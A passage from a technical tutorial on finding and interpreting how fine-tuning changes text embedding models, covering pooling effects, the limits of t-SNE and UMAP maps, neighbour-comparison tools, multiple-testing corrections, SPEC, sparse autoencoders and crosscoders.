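| Average | −0.18 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning gave the two number words strong but opposite sentiment associations, so their average moved slightly closer to neutral. The lean from the earlier control-run example avoids this cancellation because it ignores the sign. An unsigned score, however, can't show whether every item in a group moved the same way, so it's best to compute both signed and unsigned scores.

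The choice of test texts can hide just as much. Testing only on held-out film reviews, for example, won't show how the representations of invoices changed. In experiments by Merchant and colleagues, representations of texts from other domains changed much less, so even when a test includes such texts, a few badly affected ones are easy to miss among many that barely moved.

Tests for particular properties are similarly narrow. Merchant and colleagues measured linguistic information with probes, small classifiers that each detect one property, and warn that a probe can learn to ignore everything else.

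### What pooling hides

In a transformer, mean pooling dilutes changes to individual tokens before anyone computes a score. Suppose a text has 50 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and an average similarity of 0.5 to one another. If fine-tuning turns one token's vector by 90° and leaves the rest unchanged, that token has a drift of 1. The mean-pooled vector moves by $\sqrt2/50$, or about 0.028, and the text's drift is below 0.001.

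In *Train and You'll Miss It*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on two text tasks and measured the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors, both for pooled vectors and for matching tokens. They did the same for image models applied to video, with image regions in place of tokens.

| Task | Lowest similarity before pooling | Similarity after pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam comments (text) | 0.313 | 0.735 |
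| Weather (text) | 0.293 | 0.677 |
| Basketball (video, BiT-M model) | −0.061 | 0.907 |
| Tennis (video, ResNet-101 model) | 0.323 | 0.113 |

The comparison exaggerates how much change pooling hides, because the figure before pooling is the lowest token similarity. The least similar token would score below the pooled vector in most texts even if pooling hid very little. The average token similarity would have been a fairer comparison. Pooling also doesn't always hide change. In the tennis row, the pooled vectors differed more than any matching pair of regions did.

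Pooled similarity was also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning improved scores. The fine-tuned model beat a single layer trained on the original embeddings by 10.6 points in the basketball task, where the pooled vectors hardly changed, but by only 3.4 points in the tennis task, where they changed most.

Fine-tuning can change an individual token's representation almost completely. *DeformAr* compares a model before and after fine-tuning to tag names, and reports final-layer similarities as low as 0.02 for tokens in an Arabic sentence. The most and least affected tokens were both common, so frequency alone doesn't indicate which tokens to check.

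The pooling method used in training affects where the changes appear. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical, once with the first token's vector as the sentence embedding and once with mean pooling. It then examined attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. The first token's attention changed strongly in the last two layers with first-token pooling, but much less with mean pooling.

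For a model with mean pooling, it makes sense to rank tokens as well as texts, using the token vectors from just before pooling. Short texts also help. "A 7 mm screw" has so few tokens that a change in the vector for "7" should still be visible in the pooled vector.

### What two-dimensional maps can show

A flat map of the whole comparison set is a less reliable way to spot unexpected changes than it seems. No such map can preserve all the distances between vectors of 768 numbers, and each mapping method distorts them differently.

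Principal component analysis (PCA) plots items along the two directions in which they vary most. It gives the same map every time and never makes two items look further apart than they are, but items that look close may be far apart in other directions. If the two directions hold 20% of the variance, the map leaves out 80% of the average squared distance between items, so the share of variance should be shown with the map. In a sentiment model, the main direction will mostly reflect sentiment, and a side effect in the twentieth direction won't be visible. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often use PCA to identify clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP suit that task better.

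t-SNE tries to keep near neighbours together. For each item $i$, it gives every other item $j$ a share of $i$'s attention that falls with distance:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The method chooses each width $\sigma_i$ so that every item has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets through a parameter called perplexity. It then averages the two shares for each pair and arranges points on the page so that the corresponding shares, computed from distances on the page, match these averages as closely as possible.

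Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) point out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that this formula gives the same shares if every squared distance grows by the same constant, because the numerator and every term of the denominator shrink by the same factor. Multiplying all the distances by a constant has no effect either, because $\sigma_i$ adapts. They prove that for any dataset there is another with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps but an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's silhouette score.

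A t-SNE map can hide the main effect of fine-tuning. Suppose that in the base model, reviews with the same sentiment have a cosine similarity of 0.45 and reviews with different sentiments 0.41. In the fine-tuned model, these similarities are 0.90 and 0.50. The squared distances between normalized embeddings are then 1.10 and 1.18 before fine-tuning, and 0.20 and 1.00 after. Multiplying the new squared distances by 0.1 and adding 1.08 gives the old ones, so t-SNE can produce the same map for both models, even though the silhouette score with cosine distance has risen from 0.07 to 0.80.

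Conversely, Bergam and colleagues prove that two datasets whose squared distances differ by less than 1% can produce completely different maps. Their proof uses points that are all nearly the same distance apart, but high-dimensional data often comes close to that. They also show that t-SNE can't place one point far away from all the others, and that it often draws distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. If fine-tuning moved a few texts far away from the rest, the map might still show them among the film reviews.

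UMAP, a newer method, also favours near neighbours and starts from random choices. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran it up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On some, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On a cloud of random points, the maps were almost identical every time and showed the same false dense patches. A pattern that recurs across many UMAP runs may therefore still be noise.

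One suggested method is to add a little noise to the vectors before each of many runs, align the resulting maps, and plot each point's median position. The noise is meant to break up false patterns. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced them without much effect on measures of map quality. More noise preserved the broad layout better but made close neighbours less accurate.

Distances between clusters on t-SNE and UMAP maps can also mislead. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), the relative positions and sizes of clusters on these maps need not match the original space, yet *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that researchers commonly interpret those distances. If the numbers lie next to the negative words on a UMAP map, that alone is weak evidence that they have become negative.

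Maps are still useful for deciding where to look. In the film-review study, the researcher came across the changed numbers by selecting the positive side of the map and reading the neighbour lists for the words there. Those lists came from the full vectors, so the map's distortions couldn't affect them.

### What embComp and Emblaze add

*embComp* shows how its measures are distributed over all items, so a few extreme items stay visible. One measure is neighbourhood overlap. Another, spread, takes an item's *n* nearest neighbours in one model and finds the rank of whichever is furthest from the item in the other model. Spread distinguishes a neighbour that slipped from 10th to 11th place from one that fell to 4,000th, whereas overlap counts both as the same loss. *embComp* also plots the distances to the nearest neighbours and the local density, which is the number of items within a fixed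 radius.

In its main example, two methods embedded 5,402 researchers based on co-authorship. Most researchers had similar neighbours under both methods. Those whose neighbours differed greatly had few publications and few links to other researchers. One method had packed them into a dense region, while the other had scattered them among unrelated people. The group stood out in the distribution of neighbour similarity, so nobody needed to suspect it in advance.

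The tool can also check a two-dimensional map of an embedding by treating the map as a second embedding. The overlap between each item's neighbours on the map and its neighbours in the full space shows which parts of the map are reliable. *embComp* tested a t-SNE map of documents this way and found that most documents kept their nearest neighbour, but many did not.

Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022), in *Emblaze*, address the problem of groups that move together. Their tool looks for items whose neighbour lists changed in the same way. If $G_x$ is the set of neighbours that item $x$ gained and $L_x$ the set that it lost, the distance between two items is

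$$d(x,y)=1-\tfrac12\bigl[J(G_x,G_y)+J(L_x,L_y)\bigr]$$

where $J$ is the Jaccard index. Suppose each of the twelve months has the other eleven and "calendar" as its nearest neighbours, and fine-tuning replaces "calendar" with "dull" on every list. With *k* = 12, each month's score is 11/13, or 0.85, so a ranking would put the months near the unchanged end. But they all lost the same word and gained the same word, so the distance between any two of them is 0, and they form a group. With *k* = 10 there would be nothing to compare, which is one reason to use longer lists. Emblaze uses 100 neighbours by default.

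Sivaraman and colleagues tried the tool with three researchers. One compared a BERT model before and after fine-tuning on a knowledge graph, a network of facts about everyday things. In the base model, colour words had neighbours such as "blue umbrella", which merely contain a colour. The researcher had expected this, but the tool also suggested a group of 17 musical instruments. Less common instruments such as "bagpipe" and "piccolo" had joined this group after fine-tuning.

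Another researcher drew five UMAP maps of the same 1,500 mammogram patches. In four of them, a patch labelled as a lesion landed among the normal tissue. It was probably a normal patch with the wrong label, and someone who had drawn only the fifth map would have missed it. These cases are encouraging, but Sivaraman and colleagues had no baseline, so the cases don't show how often the tool misses something.

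Emblaze can also plot both models' embeddings with a version of UMAP that penalises differences between the two maps. This makes the maps easier to compare, but it may also make real changes look smaller.

### A search procedure

The following order starts with the steps that require the fewest guesses:

1. Rank every item by drift, by neighbourhood overlap at a small and a large *k*, and by spread. For a transformer, rank the tokens too.
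2. Subtract the same scores from the control runs with shuffled labels, and rank by what remains.
3. Group the items at the top by the neighbours they gained and lost. A person, or one of the automatic methods in the next section, can then look for what each group has in common.
4. Test planned slices, which are sets of texts that share a feature fine-tuning might have affected by accident.
5. Correct for the number of slices, and repeat any surprising result on new texts.

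Grouping matters because a long ranking always has extreme items. If the remaining differences were normally distributed noise, about 8 of 6,000 words would still lie more than three standard deviations above the average, mixed in with the seven that really changed. Those eight would be chosen by chance, so seven numbers that all moved towards praise or blame are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Averaging over a slice can detect changes that are too small to show up in a ranking of individual texts. Suppose fine-tuning moves every text in one dialect towards the negative reviews by 0.1, on a scale where the standard deviation across texts is 0.25. No single text would stand out, but the average over 100 such texts has a standard error of 0.025, so the shift would be four standard errors.

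For a sentiment model, useful slices include:

- numbers, as ratings, sizes, prices and dates
- names of people, places and products
- negation, such as "not bad" and "no redeeming qualities"
- the same content in standard English and in a dialect
- demographic terms, such as nationalities, religions and age groups

Matched pairs work best. "The Danish customer returned the kettle" and "The Turkish customer returned the kettle" differ in one word, so if a difference in sentiment appears only after fine-tuning, it can't come from the words they share. Averaging over many such pairs keeps one odd phrasing from skewing the result. Someone still has to think of each slice, so slices can't replace the ranking.

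### Correcting for the number of slices

The more comparisons someone makes, the more likely one is to look interesting by chance. With 20 independent slices and no real effects, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance threshold is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) warn in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* that people who explore data by eye run the same risk. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and insights*, cite an experiment in which participants had to report any reliable observations about an artificial dataset. Over 60% of the "insights" they reported were false. Tools that make it easy to browse hundreds of neighbour lists could make the problem worse, which is another reason to be careful with the 10.7 insights per person in the Embedding Comparator study.

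The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of slices. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05\,i/m$, where $i$ is its position, and accepts everything up to that point. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted results should then be false, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Here is an invented example with eight slices:

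| Slice | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | 0.001 | 0.006 | both |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.013 | both |
| Dialect | 0.016 | 0.019 | Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| First names | 0.041 | 0.025 | neither |
| Occupations | 0.11 | 0.031 | neither |
| Place names | 0.28 | 0.038 | neither |
| Religions | 0.46 | 0.044 | neither |
| Product codes | 0.73 | 0.050 | neither |

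Without a correction for multiple testing, first names would also have counted as a finding. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice when searching for unexpected changes, because a follow-up test is enough to rule out a false lead, while a missed side effect may reach users.

The p-values should come from differences between training runs, so the number of runs limits how small they can be. With five real-label and five shuffled-label runs, there are 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five. A one-sided test that compares the real division with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/252, or about 0.004. The Bonferroni threshold for 20 slices is 0.0025, so no slice could pass, however large the effect. With six runs of each kind, there are 924 divisions and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is below the threshold.

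Testing all the slices together avoids the problem:

1. For each slice, divide the excess over the shuffled runs by its standard error.
2. Divide the ten runs into two groups in each of the 252 possible ways. Each time, recompute these values for all slices and keep only the largest.
3. Accept a slice if at most 12 of the 252 largest values (5%) are as high as its own value in the real division.

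This accounts for the number of slices and any overlap between them, and it works with five runs of each kind. Printing an interval beside each slice's result is also worthwhile, since Sarma and colleagues found that people made fewer false discoveries when charts showed the uncertainty than when nothing corrected for multiple comparisons.

None of these corrections works for a pattern noticed while browsing, because nobody knows how many other patterns would also have seemed notable. Such a pattern needs a new test, which for the film-review numbers would mean writing new sentences with ratings, sizes and dates, predicting which way each should move, and then embedding them with models from new training runs.

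## Working out what the changes mean

Ranking and grouping the items that moved produces lists, such as items 6, 7, 8 and 9, but an analyst still has to work out what the items on a list have in common. This may be obvious for single words, but fifty texts that moved together might share a topic, tone, length and source, and the fine-tuned model could be grouping them by any of these. The analyst can compare both models with an outside reference, search for groups that only one model keeps together, or break the vectors into parts with recognisable meanings. Each method gives possible explanations, which then need testing.

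### Comparing both models with an outside reference

An outside reference is a table of distances between the same items from a source other than the two models, such as human ratings. The analyst computes the RSA score (the rank correlation of pairwise distances) between the reference and each model, and checks whether fine-tuning raised it. Ideally, the analyst repeats this with a reference for each rival explanation.

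The six-word example needs two references. One sets the distance between two words to 0 if they have the same sentiment and 1 if not. The other sets it to 0 if both words or neither are numbers, and 1 if only one is.

| Reference | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | −0.28 | 0.85 |
| Number or not | 0.87 | −0.28 |

The scores of 0.85 and 0.87 are the highest possible here because the references take only two values. So the base model grouped the words by kind, and the fine-tuned model groups them by sentiment. Using only the sentiment reference would have shown the improvement in grouping by sentiment but not the loss of grouping by kind.

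Zhu and colleagues did this with the Qwen3 models they had fine-tuned on posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health and 11 controls such as r/jokes and r/personalfinance. The reference was a table of 14 symptoms in which two people, one with a background in clinical psychology and the other in computational linguistics, independently marked the symptoms that define each community. They agreed on 94.1% of the entries, and a third person settled the rest.

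The distance between two communities is 1 minus the Jaccard index of their symptom lists. Depression and SuicideWatch share seven of the ten symptoms on their combined lists, so they are 0.3 apart. Addiction and alcoholism have identical lists, so their distance is 0. The table is crude in places. For example, autism's list has only one symptom, social withdrawal, so autism is as far from ADHD as from r/guns.

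For each model, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each community's posts and compared the distances between these averages with the symptom table.

| Communities compared | 0.6B, base | 0.6B, fine-tuned | 4B, base | 4B, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 on mental health | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| All 28 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| All 28, controlling for the split | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

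The scores for all 28 communities are higher but less informative. The controls have no symptoms, so the 242 of 378 pairs that include a control can't be used to tell which symptoms two communities share. A table that records only whether two communities are in the same group, mental health or control, correlates with the symptom table at 0.71, slightly higher than the smaller base model's score. Most of the effect of fine-tuning is also lost in the full set. Fine-tuning added 0.17 to the smaller model's score within the mental-health communities but only 0.05 across all 28.

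The last row uses a partial correlation, which estimates how far the model $M$ and the expert table $E$ agree beyond what a third table $C$ can account for:

$$\rho_{ME\cdot C}=\frac{\rho_{ME}-\rho_{MC}\,\rho_{EC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{MC}^2)(1-\rho_{EC}^2)}}$$

The rise in scores is odd because the training labels contained no symptoms. The training probably separated communities that were easy to tell apart, while those with similar posts stayed relatively close. Zhu and colleagues produced this pattern in a simulation with six artificial categories. But posts can be similar for reasons other than symptoms, such as covering the same topics or being written by people who post in both communities.

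The researchers therefore controlled for several alternative explanations. Writing style, such as sentence length and the share of function words, accounted for only 0.06 to 0.08 of the score, and topic accounted for 0.28 to 0.30. With topic's contribution removed, the smaller model scored 0.42 before fine-tuning and 0.47 after it, and the larger model scored 0.45 and 0.49. Most of the original gain of about 0.05 remained.

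But these controls appear to apply to all 28 communities, so the split may still inflate what remains. The largest gains, within the 17 mental-health communities, have no control for topic. The topic model was built from the embeddings under study, so controlling for it may remove some of the structure the researchers wanted to measure. Their confidence intervals come only from resampling posts, so repeat runs with other seeds and with shuffled community labels would help.

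For a sentiment model, the reference could be a table of words that people have rated for pleasantness, with a second table for topic. The main weakness of this approach is that it can only detect groupings someone has already thought of.

### SPEC

SPEC needs no reference. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, designed it to find groups that one model holds together and another doesn't:

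1. Compute the two models' similarity matrices, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, as for CKA but without centring.
2. Subtract them: $\Lambda=(L-K)/n$. An entry is positive if two items have become more alike.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, which are the vectors $\mathbf{v}$ for which $\Lambda\mathbf{v}=\lambda\mathbf{v}$. Each has one entry per item.
4. For the largest positive eigenvalues $\lambda$, read the items with the largest entries. The fine-tuned model groups these more strongly. For the most negative eigenvalues, the base model does.

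To see why this works, suppose the similarity between every two of $m$ items rises from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes. Then $\Lambda$ has an eigenvector with equal entries for those $m$ items and zeros for the rest, and its eigenvalue is $(m-1)/n$.

In the six-word example, the largest eigenvalue is 0.92. Its eigenvector separates the words by sentiment, with entries of about 0.41 for "good", "great" and "seven" and about −0.4 for the other three words. The most negative eigenvalue is −0.60, and its eigenvector separates the four opinion words from the two numbers. Cosine similarity can put two opposed groups into one eigenvector, so it is worth reading the words with the most positive entries and those with the most negative.

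An ordinary eigenvector computation on 100,000 texts would be far too slow, because the time grows with the cube of $n$. Jalali and colleagues prove that a much smaller matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues:

$$\Gamma=\frac1n\begin{pmatrix}Y^\top Y & Y^\top X\\ -X^\top Y & -X^\top X\end{pmatrix}$$

For two 1,024-dimensional models, $\Gamma$ has 2,048 rows, regardless of the number of texts. Multiplying an eigenvector of $\Gamma$ by the matrix $[\,Y\;X\,]$ gives the corresponding eigenvector of $\Lambda$.

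SPEC also works with a Gaussian kernel, a similarity measure that falls off quickly with distance, but this requires approximating the kernel with random features. In one test on images, the groups were inconsistent with 3,000 or fewer features and clean with 6,000, yet the main experiments used only 2,000. Cosine similarity needs no approximation, so it's the safer choice.

SPEC favours large groups. If 7 words out of 6,000 come together, their eigenvalue is at most about 0.001, while the split by sentiment among the reviews in the earlier t-SNE example has an eigenvalue of 0.18. Running SPEC on only the items at the top of the ranking, or on favourable reviews alone, makes small groups easier to detect.

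Most of the evidence comes from images. In one test, the researchers pasted unrelated words onto photographs and compared CLIP, which learns from captioned images, with DINOv2, which learns from images alone. SPEC correctly showed that CLIP grouped the photos by the pasted words, while DINOv2 grouped them by what they depicted.

Another test used 10,000 sentences written by GPT-4o. CLIP's text model grouped them by the objects they mentioned, such as cameras, while RoBERTa grouped them by profession and gender, such as female firefighters. These groups were easy to recognise because the sentences followed a template with ten professions and ten objects. The test also compared two unrelated models, whereas a base model and its fine-tuned version will usually differ less, and in ways that are harder to put into words.

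### Representational Difference Explanations

*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) uses ranks instead of similarities for the same purpose. Let $a_{ij}$ be item $j$'s rank among the nearest neighbors of item $i$ in the fine-tuned model, and $b_{ij}$ its rank in the base model.

1. For every pair, compute

$$G_{ij}=\tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{a_{ij}-b_{ij}}{\min(a_{ij},b_{ij})}\right)$$

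2. Turn this into an affinity, $F_{ij}=\exp(-\beta G_{ij})$, and average $F$ with its transpose. Pairs that are closer in the fine-tuned model get high values.
3. Divide the items into $m+1$ groups by spectral clustering, which cuts as few high-affinity links as possible while keeping the groups reasonably balanced. Drop the group with the lowest average affinity.
4. In each remaining group, find the item with the strongest links to its nearest neighbours, and show it together with those neighbours.
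5. Swap the models and repeat, to find groups that only the base model holds together.

Dividing by the smaller rank makes changes among close neighbours count most. An item that rises from 101st to 1st contributes −100 before scaling, while one that rises from 600th to 500th contributes −0.2. The constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set how sharply the scores respond.

The method recovered differences that the researchers had created on purpose. In one case they removed the concept "spotted wing" from a model that describes birds, and the method showed a group that mixed birds with and without spots. They also compared CLIP with a version fine-tuned on wildlife photos. The fine-tuned version formed tighter groups for two species of maple in autumn colours than the original did.

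The researchers scored methods by how often two items shown together were closer in one model than in the other. Their method unsurprisingly beat all the alternatives, since it selects items by almost exactly this criterion. They warn against optimising the score directly, because two methods with equal scores can highlight different things. They tested at most 5,000 items because the method stores a distance for every pair.

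An optional step first fits a linear map that makes the two models as alike as possible by CKA. A linear map can stretch the direction that separates praise from blame, which may be most of what fine-tuning did, so this step can remove the main change from the comparison. A group that disappears after this step was probably already present in the base model, and fine-tuning only gave it more weight.

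Both methods use only the vectors, so they run on text without modification, but the results are harder to interpret than with images. A person can see at a glance what nine photographs have in common, while nine reviews take a few minutes to read and usually share several things. A language model can suggest descriptions, much as Kondapaneni and colleagues used a model that reads images. Each description is only a hypothesis, because the model will nearly always produce one.

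### Probes and difference vectors

A probe can check whether the embeddings contain a suspected property. Like the topic classifier described earlier, a linear probe fits a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is positive for texts with the property and negative for the others. Retraining it on shuffled labels shows how much accuracy is possible by chance.

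A good probe score doesn't mean the model groups items by the property. In the fine-tuned circle, a straight line cutting the circle at 14° and 155° separates the two numbers from the four opinion words. A probe could therefore identify numbers perfectly, even though "seven" and "three" are 130° apart and neither is among the other's nearest neighbours. Probes are better at showing that fine-tuning has removed something than at explaining a new group.

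Difference vectors require no labels. The difference for item $i$ is $\boldsymbol\delta_i=\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{x}_i$, and averaging these differences over many items leaves the movement they share. As with drift, this only makes sense if the two models' axes line up.

In generative language models, this average can reveal what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts, not chosen for any connection with the training, through each model before and after fine-tuning. They then averaged the difference between the activations (a layer's internal vectors) at the first five tokens.

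They then translated the average difference into words by feeding it into the model and recording the tokens it predicted. For the cake model, these tokens included "culinary". On average, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the kind of model. They also added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote, which made its answers resemble the training data.

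In a test, an AI agent tried to work out what each model had been trained on. With these results and five prompts, it found at least the general subject or type of training for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chatbot, left little or no trace.

Fine-tuning on film reviews is narrow, so it might leave a similar trace in an embedding model. Most embedding models can't write text, but an analyst can list the texts that lie furthest along the average difference. An identical shift for every text would reveal the subject of the training, but it wouldn't explain why some texts changed neighbours, because it leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged. To explain that, it's more useful to average the numbers and the other words separately, subtract one average from the other, and check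 whether the result points towards praise or blame.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_j c_j\,\mathbf{w}_j,\qquad c_j\ge 0$$

Each $\mathbf{w}_j$ is a direction, or feature, and $c_j$ is how strongly the text activates it. Training minimises $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ and either allows only a fixed number of active features or adds a penalty on their total activation, $\lambda\sum_j c_j$. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as sports statistics.

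Sparse autoencoders work on embedding models. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on about 3.8 million sentences embedded with e5-large-v2, and the dictionary explained more than 92% of the variance. *Xetrieval* (2026) trained one on query and document embeddings and had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it most. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) and *Latent Terms* (2026) also apply the method to search models. Each dictionary describes a single model, so it doesn't by itself show what fine-tuning changed.

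One way to compare two models is to train the dictionary on the base model, run it on both, and list the features whose average activation changed most. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with the generative model Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. The paper argues that because the dictionary stays fixed, any change in the features reflects a change in the model. But if fine-tuning creates a direction that the base model never used, the dictionary has no feature for it. If the dictionary reconstructs film reviews much less accurately after fine-tuning, it is probably missing something important.

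*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) instead uses a separate dictionary for each model. In one layer of BERT, words such as "cast", "plot" and "director" had high activations after fine-tuning, and the activations also reflected whether the sentiment was positive or negative. This is close to the film-review case. However, separate dictionaries are hard to compare because each can divide up the space differently. They can also miss a difference entirely, as sparse autoencoders and similar methods did when Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two versions of a digit classifier with accuracies of 94% and 98%.

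Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries trained on a fine-tuned model had lower reconstruction error and used fewer features per text than those trained on the base model, but the base model's dictionaries were far better at detecting AI-written text.

Checking what a feature does is more informative. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that shows how a text classifier's predictions and errors vary with each feature. Users can also type in their own text to see whether it activates a feature. With a sentiment classifier, they could type "7 mm" to test whether a supposed "rating" feature also responds to numbers that aren't ratings.

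### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models. It computes a single set of activations $\mathbf{z}$ from the two vectors of the same text and reconstructs each vector with its own directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{base}}\,\mathbf{z},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}=W_{\text{ft}}\,\mathbf{z}$$

Every feature $i$ therefore has two directions, $\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}}$. Their relative length shows which model uses the feature:

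$$R_i=\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}}\|}$$

A value of 0.5 means both models use it equally, and a value near 1 means it is new in the fine-tuned model.

Crosscoders tend to miss small changes. A feature that occurs in both models helps with both reconstructions, so training favours shared features over new ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known answers, this method found more of the features that only one model had, but usually produced more false positives.

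Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further and train the dictionary to predict the difference between the models as well. They add the loss

$$L_\Delta=\bigl\|(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{x})-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{z}_\Delta\bigr\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{z}_\Delta$ contains only features outside the shared part, so shared features can't absorb the difference. They tried it on ten narrowly fine-tuned language models. In all ten, at least one of the three features with the most extreme relative lengths matched the training and changed the model's behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened it. A crosscoder with a designated shared part succeeded on six, and ordinary ones on no more than five. When they compared a model with an exact copy of itself, every feature had a relative length within 0.01 of 0.5, so the method doesn't seem to invent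 differences.

However, the Delta-Crosscoder was no better overall than the average difference vectors of Minder and colleagues, which are much simpler to compute. An AI grader gave the two methods similar scores on three kinds of fine-tuning and scored the average differences higher on the fourth. It therefore makes sense to start with the average differences. A crosscoder becomes worthwhile if the training changed several things at once, because it can separate them.

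No one seems to have published a crosscoder that compares an embedding model before and after fine-tuning. It is possible in principle, but an embedding model gives only one vector per text after pooling, so training the crosscoder would need either millions of texts or the token vectors from before pooling. Results may also differ between embedding models. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025) repeated an earlier study of what search training changes inside a model and found that the changes varied with the training recipe, the pooling and the type of base model.

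### Testing a proposed explanation

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes that explanations should be understandable, testable in controlled experiments, and precise enough to use for changing a model's behaviour. An explanation such as "the model learned that reviewers give ratings out of ten" is already easy to understand, so it mainly needs to be tested in controlled experiments.

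The test described earlier, predicting which way new items will move, works best on items for which rival explanations lead to different predictions. For instance, one explanation might be that the model learned about ratings, and another that it learned only that higher numbers are better.

| Phrase | If it learned ratings | If it learned that higher is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "4 out of 10" | towards blame | towards blame |
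| "4 out of 5" | towards praise | towards blame |
| "a 9 mm screw" | little change | towards praise |

The phrase in the top row can't distinguish between the explanations, and a test made up of such phrases would seem to confirm both. With an even chance on each of 12 phrases, someone guessing would get at least 10 right 1.9% of the time. Related phrases tend to move together, though, so they count as fewer than 12 independent tests. To test the proposed description of a group of longer texts, someone who has never seen the group can use it to sort new texts. If the description is right, the new texts that fit it should lie closer together in the fine-tuned model than in the base model.

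Another test is to remove the direction that supposedly causes the grouping and measure again, as Rajaee and Pilehvar did with the strongest directions. For a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, replace each vector $\mathbf{y}$ with

$$\mathbf{y}'=\mathbf{y}-(\mathbf{y}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

In the fine-tuned circle, one direction runs from the average negative word to the average positive word. Removing that direction leaves each word with a position on a line.

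| seven | three | bad | great | good | awful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

"Seven" and "three" are nearest neighbours again, so the sentiment direction had separated them. In a real model, sentiment may occupy several directions, and removing only one could leave most of the grouping intact.

Minder and colleagues ran this test but set the component along $\mathbf{u}$ back to its value in the base model instead of to zero. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their own training texts, so the direction was useful there. On ordinary text, two of the three models improved, which suggests that the direction reflected overfitting. For comparison, they replaced the component along the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen tokens, which had little effect in most cases. They avoided purely random directions because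 a model may barely use them, which would make almost any real direction look important.

The strongest test is to change the training data and fine-tune again. Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces arose because all the training texts shared a subject, so they mixed in unrelated text. Adding even a tenth as much unrelated text as training text weakened the traces considerably. For the film reviews, the equivalent test would be to delete every rating from the training texts and fine-tune again with several seeds. If "7" still ends up among the words of praise, the model must have learned that association from something other than the ratings.

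## Testing whether the changes matter outside the task

The shift of "7" towards words of praise may make no noticeable difference on a film site, but it could make an invoice search return odd results. The reason for a shift doesn't show whether it matters, and its size is a poor guide to how much harm it does, so both models have to be tested on the tasks the embeddings are for.

### Large harmless changes and small costly ones

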